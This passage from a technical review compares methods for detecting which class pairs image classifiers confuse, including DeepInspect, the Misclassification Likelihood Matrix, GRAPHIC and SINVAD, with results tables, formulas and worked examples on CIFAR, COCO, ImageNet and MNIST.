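Tian and colleagues checked the flagged pairs against the errors on labelled test images. For each pair, they averaged the error rates in the two directions. *ClassSim* (2018) had already proposed this average as a measure of class similarity. A pair counted as truly confused if its average was more than one standard deviation above the mean for all pairs. For their networks that list every object in a picture, an error meant naming both objects of a pair, such as a keyboard and a mouse, when only one was there.

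The paper gives an average precision of 72.6%, which means that about 73% of the flagged pairs were truly confused. This figure matches the average for five networks when DeepInspect reports only the closest 1% of pairs:

| Image collection | DeepInspect | Distance between final weights | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 100% | 84% | 3% |
| COCO with gender labels | 100% | 94% | 3% |
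| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 45% | 4% |
| ImageNet | 22% | 32% | 1% |
| imSitu (people's activities) | 62% | not reported | 4% |

With the default cut-off, DeepInspect found at least 60% of the confused pairs on seven of the eight networks, but its precision ranged from 5% on ImageNet to 63% on one of the CIFAR-10 networks.

The baseline in the middle column represents each class by the weights that connect the network's last layer to that class's output. It needs no images, yet it did better than DeepInspect on ImageNet. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (2025) also builds a class-similarity matrix from these weights.

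Tian and colleagues also tested three CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained to resist small adversarial changes. Each network had five truly confused pairs out of 45. DeepInspect flagged 25 pairs across the three networks, including 12 of the 15 confused ones. Choosing 25 pairs at random would find about three. In all three networks it flagged cat with dog, bird with deer, and automobile with truck. The result shows that training against small changes doesn't remove the confusions. Tian and colleagues also conclude that confusion errors are a separate problem from adversarial changes, which seems too strong, since cat and dog is also the pair that pixel-level searches found most consistently.

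This evaluation counts a pair as confused only if the network mixes up the two classes in the test set, so it can't confirm a confusion that the test set misses. Of the 49 pairs in the top 1% on CIFAR-100, ten counted as false alarms. Some of these may be real confusions, because with 100 test images per class, a true error rate as high as 3% could produce no observed errors. More labelled images could help show which ones are real.

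The flagged pairs can still help repair a network. Tian and colleagues added 105 photographs, each showing an object from a confused pair on its own, and retrained the COCO network. The confusion between baseball bat and baseball glove fell from 0.23 to 0.16, and the confusion between refrigerator and oven fell from 0.14 to 0.10. They describe these results as preliminary.

### Measuring distances to class centres

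Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix*, return to the scores but look for the most extreme image instead of an average. They treat each image's ten scores as a point and find a centre $\mu_t$ for each class, starting from the average scores of the training images that the network classified correctly. For each source class, they then find the one test image whose scores come closest to the target's centre, and turn the distances into shares:

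$$D_{st} = \min_{i \in s} \lVert p(i)-\mu_t \rVert, \qquad L_{st} = \frac{1/D_{st}}{\sum_{u \neq s} 1/D_{su}}.$$

Suppose the smallest distances from any 7 to the centres of "2", "1" and "9" are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Their reciprocals are 10, 5 and 2, so the shares are 59%, 29% and 12% if we ignore the other classes.

These shares aren't probabilities of error. Doubling all the distances would leave the shares unchanged, so even a digit the network almost never misreads gets a row that adds up to 100%. A single image can also affect the shares too much. If one odd-looking 7 scored so high for "9" that its distance to that centre was 0.01, the share for 7 to 9 would jump from 12% to 87%.

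Sikar and colleagues applied 12 kinds of distortion to the MNIST test images, including blur, fog and noise, at ten levels each. The network's average accuracy on the resulting 1.2 million images fell from 98% at the mildest level to 49% at the strongest. The matrix from these images has no empty cells off the diagonal. Both it and the ordinary confusion matrix show 7 to 2 as a likely error, but its value for 9 to 7, the most frequent error on the undistorted images, is low.

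It's unclear whether this disagreement arises because the distortions change which errors are common or because one unusual image decided the cell. Sikar and colleagues propose checking whether each pair's value stays similar across the ten levels, but they don't report the results. A soft confusion matrix over the same distorted images would be a useful comparison, because it uses every image.

### Looking at earlier layers

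The last layer of a network may hide confusions that are visible earlier on. GRAPHIC, a method that Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Confusion is Real*, trains a simple linear classifier on the outputs $h^{(k)}$ of each chosen layer $k$:

$$z^{(k)} = \text{softmax}\big(W^{(k)}h^{(k)}+b^{(k)}\big).$$

The weights $W^{(k)}$ and $b^{(k)}$ come from training, and softmax converts the results into class scores. For most of the analysis, Fröhlich and colleagues train this classifier to reproduce the network's final predictions. The classifier's predictions on other labelled images give a confusion matrix for that layer.

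They treat the matrix as a network of classes, with an arrow from each source to each target. The thickness of the arrow shows the share of the source's images that end up in the target. To find groups of classes that are often confused with each other, a program looks for the grouping with the highest modularity,

$$Q = \sum_g \left(\frac{w_g}{T}-\frac{o_g\,i_g}{T^2}\right).$$

Here $T$ is the total weight of all arrows, $w_g$ is the weight of arrows inside group $g$, $o_g$ is the weight of those that start in the group, and $i_g$ is the weight of those that end in it. Suppose two groups each contain 45 of 100 confusions, and the other ten run between the groups, five in each direction. Then $Q = 2 \times (0.45-0.25) = 0.4$. Values above 0.3 usually indicate meaningful groups.

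In a CIFAR-100 network with 70% accuracy, this analysis found an arrow from flatfish to man in the second of four layers. That layer often misclassified flatfish as men but didn't make the reverse error, because many of the flatfish photographs show anglers holding up their catch. In the last layer the arrow is faint and easy to overlook, so the later layers evidently learn to separate most of these images. The arrow in the second layer therefore identifies a pair worth investigating, but it isn't evidence of a high error rate.

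The network confused maple and oak more strongly, mostly by mistaking maples for oaks. Fröhlich and colleagues noticed that the maples often had autumn colours while the oaks were mostly green. When they recoloured three autumn maples green, the network's prediction changed for all three, twice to oak and once to willow. This is in effect a small targeted search in which a person chooses the change. The recolouring also preserves the correct label, since the tree is still a maple.

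Some of the confusions came from the labels. When 31 people labelled the photographs of humans, they mixed up boy, girl and baby much as the network did, though less often.

Training the linear classifiers takes longer than any other calculation. For four layers at 15 stages of training, it took about seven hours on a fast graphics processor, even though each classifier stopped training early. Training them for only the finished network would probably take about half an hour.

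### How they compare with a search

The methods differ in what they need and what they can show:

| Method | Needs | Example image it can offer | Images it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft confusion matrix | Scores, labels | The test image that scores highest for the target | Labelled images |
| Score correlation | Raw scores | An image that scores high for both classes | Any real images |
| DeepInspect | Internal outputs | None directly | Any real images |
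| Misclassification Likelihood Matrix | Scores, labels | The image closest to the target's centre | Labelled images and distorted copies |
| GRAPHIC | Internal outputs, labels, extra training | An image that an early layer misreads | Labelled images |
| SINVAD | Predicted classes, a VAE | A new image that the classifier assigns to the target | Whatever the VAE can generate |

SINVAD needs the least access to the classifier, but the other methods mostly provide real photographs, which are realistic by definition and often already labeled. When there are many classes, computing time is the deciding factor. One pass over ImageNet's 50,000 validation images can score all 999,000 class pairs, whereas one SINVAD search per pair would take about three months. A faster measure could also shortlist pairs for SINVAD to search. Searching once in each direction for the top 1% of ImageNet pairs would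 take about 22 hours.

DeepInspect's definition of a confused pair can also be used to grade the search. In the MNIST results of Kang and colleagues, six of the 45 unordered pairs are truly confused by this definition. Six pairs have search successes more than one standard deviation above average, but only two of them, 4 with 9 and 3 with 5, meet the definition. The search's precision is therefore 33%, compared with 48% for DeepInspect on the three robust CIFAR-10 networks.

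This doesn't show that DeepInspect is better. The MNIST list is based on only 81 errors, so it depends heavily on chance. The pairs 5 with 6 and 4 with 6 have four errors each, but only 5 with 6 is on the list, because the test set contains fewer 5s than 4s. CIFAR-10 networks make many more errors, so the list DeepInspect has to match is more reliable.

A fair comparison would run both approaches on the same network. Kang and colleagues didn't test any of these measures, and the papers that introduce DeepInspect, the Misclassification Likelihood Matrix, GRAPHIC and the score correlations don't include targeted searches, so we don't know how far the two approaches agree. If they mostly agree, the 83 hours of searching add little more than new example images. If they disagree, the search may have found real confusions that no test image comes close to, or its results may only reflect the generative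 model and the search settings.

A useful test case for the original MNIST classifier is 4 to 7, where searches usually succeed but no 4 in the test set is misclassified as a 7. It would take minutes to calculate the classifier's average score for "7" on the test 4s and the correlation between its raw scores for the two classes. If these were also unusually high, a tester would have good reason to label a few thousand more 4s and look for the error.
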